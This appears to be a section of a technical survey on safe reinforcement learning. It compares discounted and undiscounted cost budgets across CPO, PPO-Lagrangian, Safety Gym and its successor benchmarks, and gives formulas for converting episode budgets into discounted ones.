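$$\hat{A}_C(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\bigl[c_{t+l} + \gamma V_C(s_{t+l+1}) - V_C(s_{t+l})\bigr].$$

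The λ in this formula is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. At λ = 1, the estimate relies mainly on the costs the robot incurred later in the run. Lowering λ reduces noise by giving more weight to the critic.

The choice of λ for cost made no difference for the point mass, but Achiam and colleagues found that λ had to be below 1 for the ant and the humanoid. Otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated how strongly cost responded to policy changes and made unsafe updates. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 and chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

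With λ = 0.5, a prediction error 10 steps after an action has a weight of about 0.001, compared with 0.95 for λ = 1. With a perfect critic, this would not matter on average, because the critic's predictions would already include all later discounted cost. With an imperfect critic, the algorithm may miss harm that appears more than a few steps after the action that caused it, even though the effective horizon is 200 steps. Achiam and colleagues call this "discounting" the constraint advantages, so a statement that CPO discounts cost may refer to γ or to λ, although only γ appears in the constraint and the bound.

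Achiam later wrote that the comparison between CPO and Lagrangian methods was "complicated" and needed further analysis, and reported that CPO performed poorly against them in Safety Gym.

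## Safety Gym (2019) and its successors: scoring by undiscounted episode cost

CPO performed poorly in the experiments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran to introduce Safety Gym. They set the limit on undiscounted episode cost and also measured reward as an undiscounted sum.

### The protocol

Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints. They combine three robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box), each at two levels of difficulty. Besides hazards, a robot may have to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The software can report a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, but the experiments merge them into a single cost, which is 1 even on a step where the robot does two unsafe things.

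Safety Gym supplies the cost of each step, and the person designing the agent chooses the criterion and the budget. Ray and colleagues chose a budget of 25 for all 18 environments.

They trained each method with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. Throughout training, they recorded episode cost, *episode return* (the average undiscounted reward per episode), and *cost rate* (the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps taken).

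An agent whose 1,000-step training episodes cost 25 on average has a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Unlike average cost, the cost rate covers every policy the agent used during training. Suppose an agent's episodes cost 75 in the first half of training and 25 in the second. Its final policy meets the budget, but its cost rate is 0.05. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate to the total because it lets them compare runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a very long run can dilute early violations, and that a run with widely varying costs can have the same rate as a steady one.

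### Results in 18 environments

To average over environments, Ray and colleagues express each score relative to PPO, a standard learning method that ignores cost. For violations they compare only the excess over the budget:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; J_C^T - 25)}{J_{C,\text{PPO}}^T - 25}.$$

If PPO has an episode cost of 125 and another method has 85, for example, the other method's normalised violation is 60/100, or 0.6. The scores at the end of training were as follows:

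| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget but lost two thirds to three quarters of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the constraint above any agent that does not, so CPO's higher return does not improve its ranking.

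CPO's violation varied widely between robots around its average. It was 0.353 with Point, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo, where CPO exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget with Doggo but earned almost no reward.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that these environments are harder than those in which Achiam and colleagues tested it. They did not test this explanation separately, and they left out the network that predicts violations, which had made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error in the earlier ant experiments.

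### Could the criterion have contributed?

If CPO had compared discounted cost with the budget of 25, it could have met its own constraint and still failed the benchmark. The scores with Point are evidence against this explanation, at least for γ = 0.99. In five of the six Point tasks, the plotted episode costs of all methods stay below 200. A cost of 200 spread evenly over the episode has a discounted total of only 20, so the constraint would have had no effect and CPO would have behaved much like the unconstrained TRPO. But TRPO's violation with Point was 0.975, against CPO's 0.353. CPO was evidently responding to cost, which suggests that it compared something closer to the undiscounted total with the budget. The argument is weaker for a discount factor nearer 1, and Ray and colleagues do not report the one they used.

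The results with Doggo also fit the original explanation better. Approximation errors are more likely when a robot is hard to control, whereas the difference between discounted and undiscounted costs should matter more for one robot than another only if their violations happen at different times.

Discounting can still affect an algorithm that measures undiscounted cost if its cost advantages come from a discounted critic. PPO-Lagrangian combines an undiscounted cost total with discounted cost advantages and came close to the budget, so discounted advantages alone do not necessarily cause failure.

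Scale is a related difficulty. The surrogate constraint of Achiam and colleagues multiplies the average advantage per step by 1/(1−γ) to get a discounted total. For undiscounted episode cost, the corresponding factor is the episode length, 1,000 steps.

The version of CPO in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has neither factor. It subtracts the budget from the measured episode cost and compares the result directly with the average advantage per step. Suppose the episode cost is 30, which is 5 over budget, and an update within the trust region could reduce the average cost advantage by 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, this is about 10 violations, more than enough to remove the excess. CPO should therefore look for an update that meets the budget at the least loss of reward. Without the factor of 1,000, it compares 5 with 0.01, so the excess appears far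 too large to remove in one update, and CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward.

The same thing happens in reverse below the budget. At an episode cost of 20, an update could add 10 violations and take the policy over the limit, but the calculation compares the remaining 5 with 0.01, so CPO updates the policy as if there were no constraint. The line search hardly helps, because it allows the average cost advantage to rise by as much as 5 per step. In effect, CPO optimizes reward whenever the last measured cost was below 25 and reduces cost whenever it was above. This can keep the episode cost near the budget, but CPO no longer takes the careful steps near the limit that Achiam and colleagues designed it to take.

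FSRL, another open-source library, also adds the advantage to the average episode cost without a factor for episode length. By default it first rescales the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it adds a term measured in standard deviations to one measured in violations per episode. Its default discount factor is 0.99.

Neither library produced the 2019 scores. OpenAI released the original code separately, as Safety Starter Agents, when it announced the benchmark in *Safety Gym*. The missing factor in the later libraries therefore isn't evidence of a fault in the original runs. Lagrangian methods are also less sensitive to scaling errors, because the multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost falls.

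### Bullet-Safety-Gym: CPO with a known discount factor

A later benchmark, *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), shows that CPO can do well on undiscounted scores when it trains with γ = 0.99. The benchmark combines four robots with four tasks, including the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments. It again constrains the undiscounted sum of costs over a finite episode, but each environment has its own limit. A single budget of 25 would make little sense because plotted costs are around 1 per episode or less in the Gather tasks, where touching a bomb is rare, and reach the hundreds in the Run tasks.

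Gronauer considers only whether the finished policy is safe, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the cost rate. The robots explore randomly in training but not in the final tests. CPO, again without the network that predicts violations, stayed within the limit in 13 of the 16 environments, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian. In the other three, CPO exceeded the limit by 2%, 5% and 21%.

An undiscounted score and a discount factor of 0.99 are therefore not enough to make CPO fail. However, the comparison with Safety Gym is loose because the tasks and tuning differ. Gronauer searched a grid of settings for each method and environment and chose the one with the highest return among those that met the limit, while Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand.

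### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe: the budget of 25 becomes a default

Safety-Gymnasium keeps many of Safety Gym's tasks and adds others, and OmniSafe is a library of algorithms to run on them. *OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, reports tests of its algorithms in Safety Gym and in tasks with a speed limit, to check that their results match those in the original papers.

The OmniSafe library's published benchmark, *On-Policy Algorithms*, uses a budget of 25 in all 14 tasks, eight of them navigation tasks and six with speed limits. It gives the cost after 10 million training steps but no discount factor for cost. The same budget is much stricter in some tasks than in others. In PointGoal1, TRPO without a constraint has an episode cost of 46 and would have to reduce that cost by a little under half to meet the budget. In the speed-limit task for a humanoid robot, PPO has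 a cost of 960 and would have to reduce it by 97%.

CPO meets the budget in all six speed-limit tasks and exceeds it in all eight navigation tasks. Its average cost in the navigation tasks is about 40, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Applying Ray and colleagues' formula to the mean costs gives violations of about 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03. CPO is again the worst of the three, but by much less than in 2019. This version lacks the factor for episode length, so omitting that factor does not necessarily cause a failure as large as the original one. Part of the improvement may be because the tasks leave out Doggo and box-pushing.

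The mean costs also don't show how much the results vary. In PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99 and CPO has 28.84 ± 7.76, so PPO-Lagrangian is closer to the budget on average but much less consistent. An OmniSafe case study plots the distribution of episode costs over all of training, with five seeds, and finds large fluctuations for both methods. The plots leave out values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may omit some of the most dangerous episodes.

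An undiscounted total can mislead when episodes differ in length. Two other methods in the benchmark, PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated, each have a cost of exactly 25.00, with no variation, in five of the eight navigation tasks, probably because the episode stops once the robot has used up its budget. A robot that reaches 25 violations after 200 steps then has the same episode cost as one that reaches 25 after 1,000, although the first robot's cost per step is 0.125 and the second's is 0.025.

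### The convention in 2024–2026

Researchers still score agents by undiscounted totals, as Ray and colleagues did in Safety Gym in 2019, and some have begun to build algorithms for that criterion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) introduced a method for estimating undiscounted constraints over a finite horizon, and CGPO, an algorithm that uses these estimates to update the policy. The paper describes CGPO as, to its authors' knowledge, the first deep safe reinforcement learning algorithm that handles such constraints effectively.

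Other recent work often uses the term "cumulative" cost, which can mean either a discounted or an undiscounted sum. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes Safety Gym as evaluating algorithms by task performance and cumulative safety cost, which in Safety Gym is an undiscounted sum. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe the CMDP requirement as keeping expected cumulative cost below a limit. Many papers on CMDPs define expected cumulative cost as a discounted sum.

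The budget of 25 is also still used, as in Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 experiments, but FSRL's default for CPO is 10.

### "Episodic" constraints with discounted formulas

A single paper can use both criteria. The "episodic constraint" of Zhang and colleagues is a discounted sum, but their graphs show the cost rate within each episode, which counts every step equally. The cost in their experiments is 0 or 1 per step, so this rate is the fraction of unsafe steps.

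The difference affects a conversion in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues observe that a policy will satisfy the episodic constraint if its expected cost on every step is at most

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,d.$$

This is correct for their formula, because a cost of ε on every step has a discounted sum of ε/(1−γ), which equals d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the allowed cost is 0.25 per step. A reader who takes "episodic" to mean a plain total would divide 25 by 1,000 and allow 0.025 per step, which is the cost rate in Safety Gym.

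The slip has little effect on the paper's own comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues want policies with no violations, and the discounted and undiscounted criteria agree when the budget is zero.

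## PPO-Lagrangian: an undiscounted multiplier and a discounted gradient

The common implementations of PPO-Lagrangian compare undiscounted episode cost with the budget but update the policy using discounted cost advantages. This combination helps explain how an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 can keep its episode cost close to 25, and which violations it is likely to miss.

### One training iteration

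In OmniSafe's code, each iteration starts by running the current policy for a batch of steps. The program sums each finished episode's costs without discounting and averages the totals. It also estimates a reward advantage $A_R$ and a cost advantage $A_C$ for every step.

Next, the program updates the multiplier λ. The rule in OmniSafe's documentation, with the floor at zero that the code adds, is

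$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C^T - d)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{J}_C^T$ is the average episode cost just measured and η is a learning rate. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 50 and η = 0.035, λ rises by 0.875. In practice the code leaves the size of the step to an optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so its first step is 0.035 whether the policy is 1 violation over the budget or 500.

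Only then does the program update the policy, using the new λ and the combined advantage

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 3, the combined advantage is a quarter of the reward advantage minus three quarters of the cost advantage. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one iteration. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ. When λ is very large, the update is almost entirely aimed at reducing cost.

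A second library, Safe Policy Optimization, follows the same pattern. In the examples in its *Lagrangian Methods*, the multiplier depends on episode cost and the combined advantage has the same formula. The default discount factor is 0.99. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues describe the method more generally, as gradient ascent on the policy and descent on λ.

A budget of 25 therefore means 25 violations per episode, whatever the discount factor.

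### Why episode cost settles near the budget

The multiplier rule keeps a running total of how far the policy has been over or under budget. Adding up N updates gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat{J}_{C,k}^T - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_N-\lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

If λ rises from 0 to 5 over 500 updates with η = 0.035, the measured episode cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.29 violations on average. The critic's discount factor does not appear in this inequality. As long as λ stays bounded, the average excess approaches zero or becomes negative over many updates, however badly the critic predicts.

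The inequality concerns only the average cost over training, so costs could swing between 5 and 45 and still satisfy it. It holds for the plain rule and only roughly for Adam. OmniSafe lets the user cap λ, and once λ reaches the cap, the cost can stay above the budget indefinitely. Most importantly, λ stays bounded only if raising it eventually reduces episode cost, which does depend on the critic.

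Suppose a shortcut earns 2 units of reward and causes one violation 69 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the critic counts that violation as half a unit, so λ has to exceed 4 to make the shortcut unattractive, whereas any λ above 2 would be enough without discounting. If such shortcuts keep the measured cost above the budget, λ keeps rising until it passes 4, and the higher penalty makes up for the critic's underestimate.

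But the same λ applies to every violation. At λ = 4, the robot also gives up a shortcut that earns 3 units of reward for one immediate violation, even though the shortcut was the better use of the budget. PPO-Lagrangian can therefore reach the right number of violations but lose some reward because it allows the wrong ones.

### The missing step weight

The policy update also differs from the theory in another way. For a discounted objective, the exact gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ is

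$$\nabla J_C^{\gamma} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\; Q_C(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The formula discounts twice. $Q_C$ discounts later costs from the moment of the action, and $\gamma^t$ discounts the whole term from the start of the episode. Most implementations keep the discount inside $Q_C$ and leave out $\gamma^t$. The policy update formula in OmniSafe's code also omits $\gamma^t$.

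The omission matters most for late violations. Take a violation at step 900 and an action at step t before it. In the exact gradient, the weight linking them is $\gamma^t \cdot \gamma^{900-t}$, which equals $\gamma^{900}$ for every t. Without the outer weight, it is $\gamma^{900-t}$, which grows as the action gets closer to the violation:

| Step of the action | Weight in the exact gradient | Weight in the common update |
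|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 400 | 0.00012 | 0.0066 |
| 800 | 0.00012 | 0.37 |
| 890 | 0.00012 | 0.90 |

The common update therefore penalises the actions taken shortly before a violation about as strongly when the violation occurs at step 900 as when it occurs at step 400. The exact gradient would hardly change Policy B from the worked case, which avoids hazards for 600 steps and then spends 400 steps in them, but the common update counts all 400 violations. They also count in full towards the measured episode cost, so λ rises. Delaying violations until late in the episode therefore loses most of its advantage.

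The outer weight multiplies the reward advantage by the same $\gamma^t$, so it never changes which of two actions looks better in a given state at a given step. It changes how much that step matters when a network uses the same parameters at many steps. If a policy had separate parameters for every state, omitting the weight might only affect the speed of learning. Laroche and Tachet (2021) proved that updates without the outer weight can still converge to the optimal policy for the discounted objective. The proof requires separate parameters for each state, known transition probabilities and exact values, none of which a neural-network agent has.

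Policy-gradient implementations almost always leave out the outer weight. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in the popular code library stable-baselines, including PPO and TRPO, and found that all eight omit it. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms pointed this out, and two made false claims about which gradient they were using.

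### Harm that arrives much later

Without the outer weight, the date of a violation matters little, but the delay between an action and the harm it causes still matters a great deal. Imagine that at step 50 the Point robot can drive down a ramp that it cannot climb again. The ramp earns it 1 extra unit of reward at once. The only way out crosses a wide hazard, which the robot reaches 500 steps after taking the ramp and needs 30 steps to cross. The choice adds 30 to the episode cost, which is more than the entire budget. A perfect critic with γ = 0.99 would predict an extra cost of

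$$\sum_{k=500}^{529} 0.99^k \approx 0.17.$$

At λ = 1, the penalty of 0.17 is far smaller than the extra reward, so the update makes the robot more likely to take the ramp. The ramp becomes unattractive only when λ exceeds about 5.8. With an undiscounted critic, any λ above 0.033 would be enough. Penalties on the steps just before the hazard would help if the robot could still turn back or go round, but here it has no other way out by then.

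The measured cost stays above 25 while the robot keeps taking the ramp, so λ may eventually reach 5.8. At that point, the robot also gives up any immediate violation that earns less than 5.8 units of reward, and its performance suffers. If the crossing took 20 steps instead of 30, λ might never rise far enough, because the robot could meet the budget by removing other violations while still using the ramp.

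A real critic's prediction errors would also have to be small enough not to hide a difference of 0.17. The costs observed in each run would help little, because with the defaults in Safe Policy Optimization (a discount factor of 0.99 and a generalised advantage estimation parameter of 0.95), a cost observed 100 steps after an action has a direct weight of about 0.002 in that action's estimated advantage.

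A longer effective horizon would solve the problem. With γ = 0.999, the predicted extra cost is 17.9, and λ needs to exceed only 0.056. Restoring the outer weight would not help, because it would shrink the reward and the cost of taking the ramp by the same factor.

### What the update optimises

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) describes the common update as an approximation that puts a discounted action value into the policy-gradient formula, and notes that researchers have often mistaken it for the gradient of the discounted objective. For an episodic task, the clearest reading is that the update is the exact gradient of *episode* cost, except that it discounts the later costs attributed to each action.

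A result by Nota and Thomas makes this more precise. They show that the common update improves the discounted value of the states the agent visits, with a weight of 1 on the starting state and 1−γ on each later one. For cost, the same weights turn discounted predictions back into an undiscounted total:

$$J_C^T = \mathbb{E}\left[V_C(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} V_C(s_t)\right],$$

provided $V_C$ counts costs only up to the end of the episode. For example, a violation at step 2 contributes $\gamma^2$ to the prediction at step 0, γ to the one at step 1 and 1 to the one at step 2. The weighted sum is $\gamma^2 + (1-\gamma)(\gamma+1)$, which equals 1.

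A change in policy affects this total by changing both the discounted cost that follows from each state and which states the agent reaches. The common update includes only the first effect. The ramp example illustrates the second, because the ramp does harm mainly by leading to states near an unavoidable hazard. The update would be complete if the policy had no influence on which states occur.

Without the second effect, the update need not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with an agent that decides in one state whether to move to a second, where it decides whether to collect a reward of 1. Parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control the two decisions. For the gradient of any smooth function, the effect of θ₂ on the update to θ₁ must equal the effect of θ₁ on the update to θ₂. In this example, the former is γ times the latter, so they differ by 1% when γ = 0.99.

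In another example, the update leads to the worst possible policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted total. The agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. If it always chooses action 1, it receives +1, −2 and +100, for a total of 99. If it always chooses action 2, it receives −1, +2 and −100, for a total of −99. With γ = 0, the common update uses only the immediate reward in each state. Action 1 is better by 2 in the first state and worse by 4 in the second, so the update moves towards action 2 until the agent always chooses it. The exact discounted gradient depends only on the first state and would move towards action 1. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and note that longer tasks can produce the same result with γ = 0.99 or higher.

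These proofs apply to exact updates averaged over many runs, with data from the current policy. In a version revised in October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that the theorem does not rule out a gradient for the temporary objective that PPO builds from each batch. With the data and advantages held fixed, that objective is an ordinary function with a gradient. But PPO replaces the objective at every iteration, and the full sequence of updates need not follow the gradient of any single function.

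In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier pushes measured episode cost towards the budget, while the policy update trades reward against cost over roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps at every stage of the episode. If training converges, the policy meets the episode budget, but it need not earn the most reward of all the policies that do. It also does not solve the discounted problem that many papers state. These implementations violate the assumption, standard in the theory of Lagrangian methods, that the policy and multiplier updates optimize the same function of π and λ.

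### Experiments with and without the step weight

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether these departures from theory help in practice. They used PPO on simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode and averaged each result over 30 runs. The tasks had rewards but no costs, so the results apply to PPO-Lagrangian only by analogy.

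The first experiments scored policies by undiscounted reward. For this objective, the outer weight is 1 and, in theory, the critic should be undiscounted. The experiments compared critics with discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 on six tasks. The best discount factor was below 1 on every task, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance.

Discounting makes the critic's training targets less noisy, but Zhang, Laroche and colleagues found evidence that it also helps for another reason. They gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should also reduce the noise. With γ = 0.99, the extra data helped or did roughly no harm, but with γ = 1 it significantly reduced performance in four of the six tasks. They then replaced discounting with a fixed horizon, so that the critic predicted the plain sum of rewards over the next H steps. When the network learned only horizons up to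 H, the best H was usually below 1,024, but when it always learned every horizon up to 1,024, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best. This suggests that a network needs different internal features for long-range predictions and has trouble learning them on its own. An undiscounted cost critic would presumably have the same difficulty, which is a reason to keep γ below 1 even when the budget is undiscounted.

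The second set of experiments scored policies by *discounted* reward, for which the correct formula includes the outer weight. DisPPO, a version of PPO that restores this weight, was compared with ordinary PPO on 12 tasks, which paired two robots with six discount factors from 0.9 to 0.995. Ordinary PPO still did better on 8 of the 12.

To find out why, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues built AuxPPO, a network with two policies that share their lower layers. The policy that controls the robot learns with weight $\gamma^t$. The other learns with weight $1-\gamma^t$ and never acts, so late steps influence behaviour only through the shared layers. AuxPPO outperformed DisPPO in all eight tasks where PPO had, and roughly matched PPO in five of them. Much of PPO's advantage therefore seems to come from using late steps as extra training data for the network.

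They also reversed the sign of the reward once $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 299 for γ = 0.99. Late rewards then favored the opposite of the behavior that scored well, and ordinary PPO did much worse than both other methods in 10 of the 12 tasks. So the common update does respond to what happens late in an episode, even where the discounted objective gives it almost no weight. This response was a disadvantage in this test, but it is useful under an undiscounted cost budget, where late violations count in full.

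### Updates before an episode ends

The multiplier can correct for the critic only if the program has an up-to-date measurement of episode cost. This is now difficult to get with fast simulators on GPUs and similar chips, because training runs thousands of robots in parallel and updates the policy after only a few steps from each.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, study this problem on versions of the Goal task for Point and Car, with 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99. By default, 2,000 robots each take 10 steps between updates, for a batch of 20,000 steps. An episode therefore spans 100 updates, and training lasts for 500 updates. If all the robots start together, new episode costs become available only five times during training, and each reflects the behaviour of 100 successive policies.

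Reusing the latest measurement until the next one is risky for a Lagrangian method. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.035, the setting Lim and Yoo use for TRPO-Lagrangian, 100 updates based on the same excess could raise λ by about 3.5 before any improvement in the policy could be measured.

They solve this by staggering the resets. They divide the robots into 100 groups and start the groups 10 steps apart in the episode. In every batch, one group covers steps 0 to 9, the next covers steps 10 to 19, and the last covers steps 990 to 999. With 2,000 robots, each group has 20 members. Every batch then includes all parts of the episode, and the current policy chose every action in it.

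Lim and Yoo estimate cost from such a batch in two ways. The sampled-cost estimate finds the average cost in each group and adds up the groups:

$$\hat{J}_C = \sum_{m=0}^{99}\; \frac{1}{E_m}\sum_{e \in \text{group } m}\; \sum_{k=0}^{9} \gamma^{10m+k}\, c_{e,\,10m+k},$$

where $E_m$ is the number of robots in group m. With γ = 1 this estimates episode cost, and with γ below 1 it estimates discounted cost. For example, if each group averages 0.25 violations in its 10 steps, the undiscounted estimate is 25. The paper defines its constraint with a discount, but in the experiments the estimate adds up the 0-or-1 costs and compares the result with the task's own budget. The results also fit an undiscounted sum, since 25 evenly spread violations have a discounted cost of only 2.5 and would leave the constraint slack.

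The critic-value estimate is the average of the cost critic's predictions over all states in the batch, which differs from both episode cost and discounted cost from the start. A violation at step 900 raises the predictions at that step and many earlier ones, adding about 0.1 to the average over 1,000 steps. A violation at step 0 raises only one prediction and adds 0.001. The average therefore gives too little weight to violations near the start, unlike discounted cost, which underweights late ones.

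The scale also differs. If violations occur at a steady rate of 25 per episode, the critic's average prediction is about 2.5, so a budget of 25 would be about ten times too loose, as in the worked case. Lim and Yoo therefore require the budget and the estimate to share a scale, and compare critic values with a limit on the critic's scale. Critic values can also be converted to episode cost, using the identity in the previous subsection on what the update optimises. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, episode cost is 10 times the average critic value plus 0.99 times the predicted cost at the start, if the predictions are accurate and count no cost after the episode ends.

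Both estimates have errors, so Lim and Yoo add a safety margin before comparing them with the limit. One part of the margin covers sampling error:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}.$$

E is the number of robots, S is the standard deviation of their individual estimates, R is the largest value one estimate can take, and δ = 0.05 is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For undiscounted sampled costs, R is 1,000, so the second term alone is 4.3 violations with 2,000 robots and 1.1 with 8,000. The other part of the margin accounts for the influence of older policies. A robot at step 500 reached its state over the previous 50 updates, and the current policy might have led it to a different state.

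The table gives the average episode costs at the end of training for CPO, over eight random seeds:

| Cost estimate | Robots | Point, no margin | Point, with margin | Car, no margin | Car, with margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest finished episodes, no staggering | 2,000 | 55.5 | – | 65.9 | – |
| Sampled costs | 2,000 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 28.6 | 14.4 |
| Sampled costs | 8,000 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 26.5 | 21.1 |
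| Critic values | 2,000 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 28.8 | 22.2 |
| Critic values | 8,000 | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 26.4 |

Staggered resets with a fresh estimate at every update removed most of the excess cost. Without a margin, CPO still went slightly over budget with either estimate. Adding the margin to sampled costs brought CPO under budget in every case, but it also cut the average reward from 14.6 to 7.6 with 2,000 Point robots and from 21.2 to 18.8 with 8,000. Nearly all of the improvement came from the allowance for sampling error, and the correction for older policies had little effect by itself.

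Critic values were less reliable than sampled costs. With critic values and 8,000 robots, CPO exceeded the budget in both tasks despite the margin, which does not cover errors in the critic's predictions. With 32,000 Point robots and no margin, the average episode cost was 25.1 with sampled costs and 26.8 with critic values.

Lim and Yoo also trained TRPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier works the same way as PPO-Lagrangian's. For the same number of simulated steps, short runs generally earned less reward than full episodes. In the same amount of real time, short runs earned more reward as the number of robots grew, and with 8,000 robots they reached a reward comparable to that of ordinary training in much less time.

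## Converting a budget from episode cost to discounted cost

PPO-Lagrangian measures the cost of finished episodes, so a budget of 25 means 25 violations per episode. Other algorithms compare the budget with the cost critic's prediction. This is common in *off-policy* learning, where the program stores individual steps in a *replay buffer* and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed. A random batch of stored steps contains no complete episode of the current policy, but the critic can predict that policy's future cost from any state in the batch. A discounted prediction is usually much smaller than the episode cost, so these algorithms need a smaller budget.

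### The formula

Suppose the expected cost is the same on every step of a T-step episode. For the episode cost to equal d, the cost per step must be d/T. Multiplying this rate by the total weight of the steps gives the discounted budget:

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

The fraction that multiplies d is the average discount weight of a step. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, it is almost exactly 0.1, so a budget of 25 becomes 2.5.

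In a long episode $\gamma^T$ is close to zero, and the formula shortens to

$$d_\gamma \approx \frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

which is the budget times the effective horizon divided by the episode length. For γ = 0.99 this also gives 2.5, but it becomes inaccurate as the effective horizon approaches the length of the episode. With γ = 0.999 the full formula gives 15.8 and the short one 25. With γ = 0.9999 they give 23.8 and 250.

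The right choice also depends on how the critic treats the time limit. The full formula suits a critic that counts no cost after step 999. Some critics, such as those of Tetteh and Fleming, are trained as though the episode continued past the limit. If cost accrues at a steady d/T per step, such a critic predicts exactly $d/((1-\gamma)T)$, however short the episode. With γ = 0.999, it would predict 25 for a policy with 25 violations per episode, so a budget of 15.8 would be too strict.

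### Who converts, and how

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) states its limit per step, so the conversion doesn't need the episode length. The budget on discounted cost is $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ is now the per-step limit of 0.025. This limit allows 25 violations over 1,000 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives a discounted budget of 2.5, the same as the short formula.

TRC applies this budget to the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of discounted cost, the average over the worst outcomes (here, the worst eighth). It estimates CVaR from the mean and standard deviation, assuming that discounted costs are normally distributed. The conversion is less accurate for the worst outcomes than for the mean. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and violations occur independently on 1% of steps. By the normal approximation, the worst eighth of 1,000-step episodes average about 15.2 violations, which converts to a discounted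 cost of 1.52. But the worst eighth of discounted costs average about 2.16, because a discounted sum depends mainly on the first few hundred steps, and random variation averages out less over fewer steps. In this case, TRC's limit is stricter than a limit of 25 on the worst eighth of episode totals.

Kim and Oh scored policies by the number of violations divided by episode length, which weights all steps equally. With the Point, Car and Doggo robots, TRC's estimated CVaR was 0.017, 0.016 and 0.019, all below the limit of 0.025. These results do not test the conversion cleanly, because training used a smooth cost instead of a count of violations. The cost rose as the robot approached a hazard and was already 0.5 at the edge.

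The full formula appears in an appendix to the paper on CVPO, an off-policy method that Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. CVPO updates its policy in two stages. It first samples several possible actions in each replayed state and gives each a weight proportional to

$$\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

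so actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost gain weight. It chooses λ and η so that the average predicted cost stays within the converted budget and the weighted actions stay close to the old policy. In the second stage, the policy network learns to imitate the weighted actions.

Liu and colleagues also used the converted budget for their off-policy comparison methods, which combined a Lagrange multiplier with three standard algorithms (SAC, DDPG and TD3). All methods used a discount factor of 0.99, and the published graphs compare undiscounted episode cost with the original limit. After training, the off-policy Lagrangian methods kept to the limit less well than the methods that learn only from fresh episodes. Conversion alone is unlikely to explain this, because CVPO used the same converted budget and kept even the third quartile of its episode costs below the limit.

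*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) extends CVPO to agents that choose both a mode, such as electric or engine power, and a continuous setting within it. Yan sets a threshold for the critic's predictions and states that it is distinct from d, the overall limit on discounted cost.

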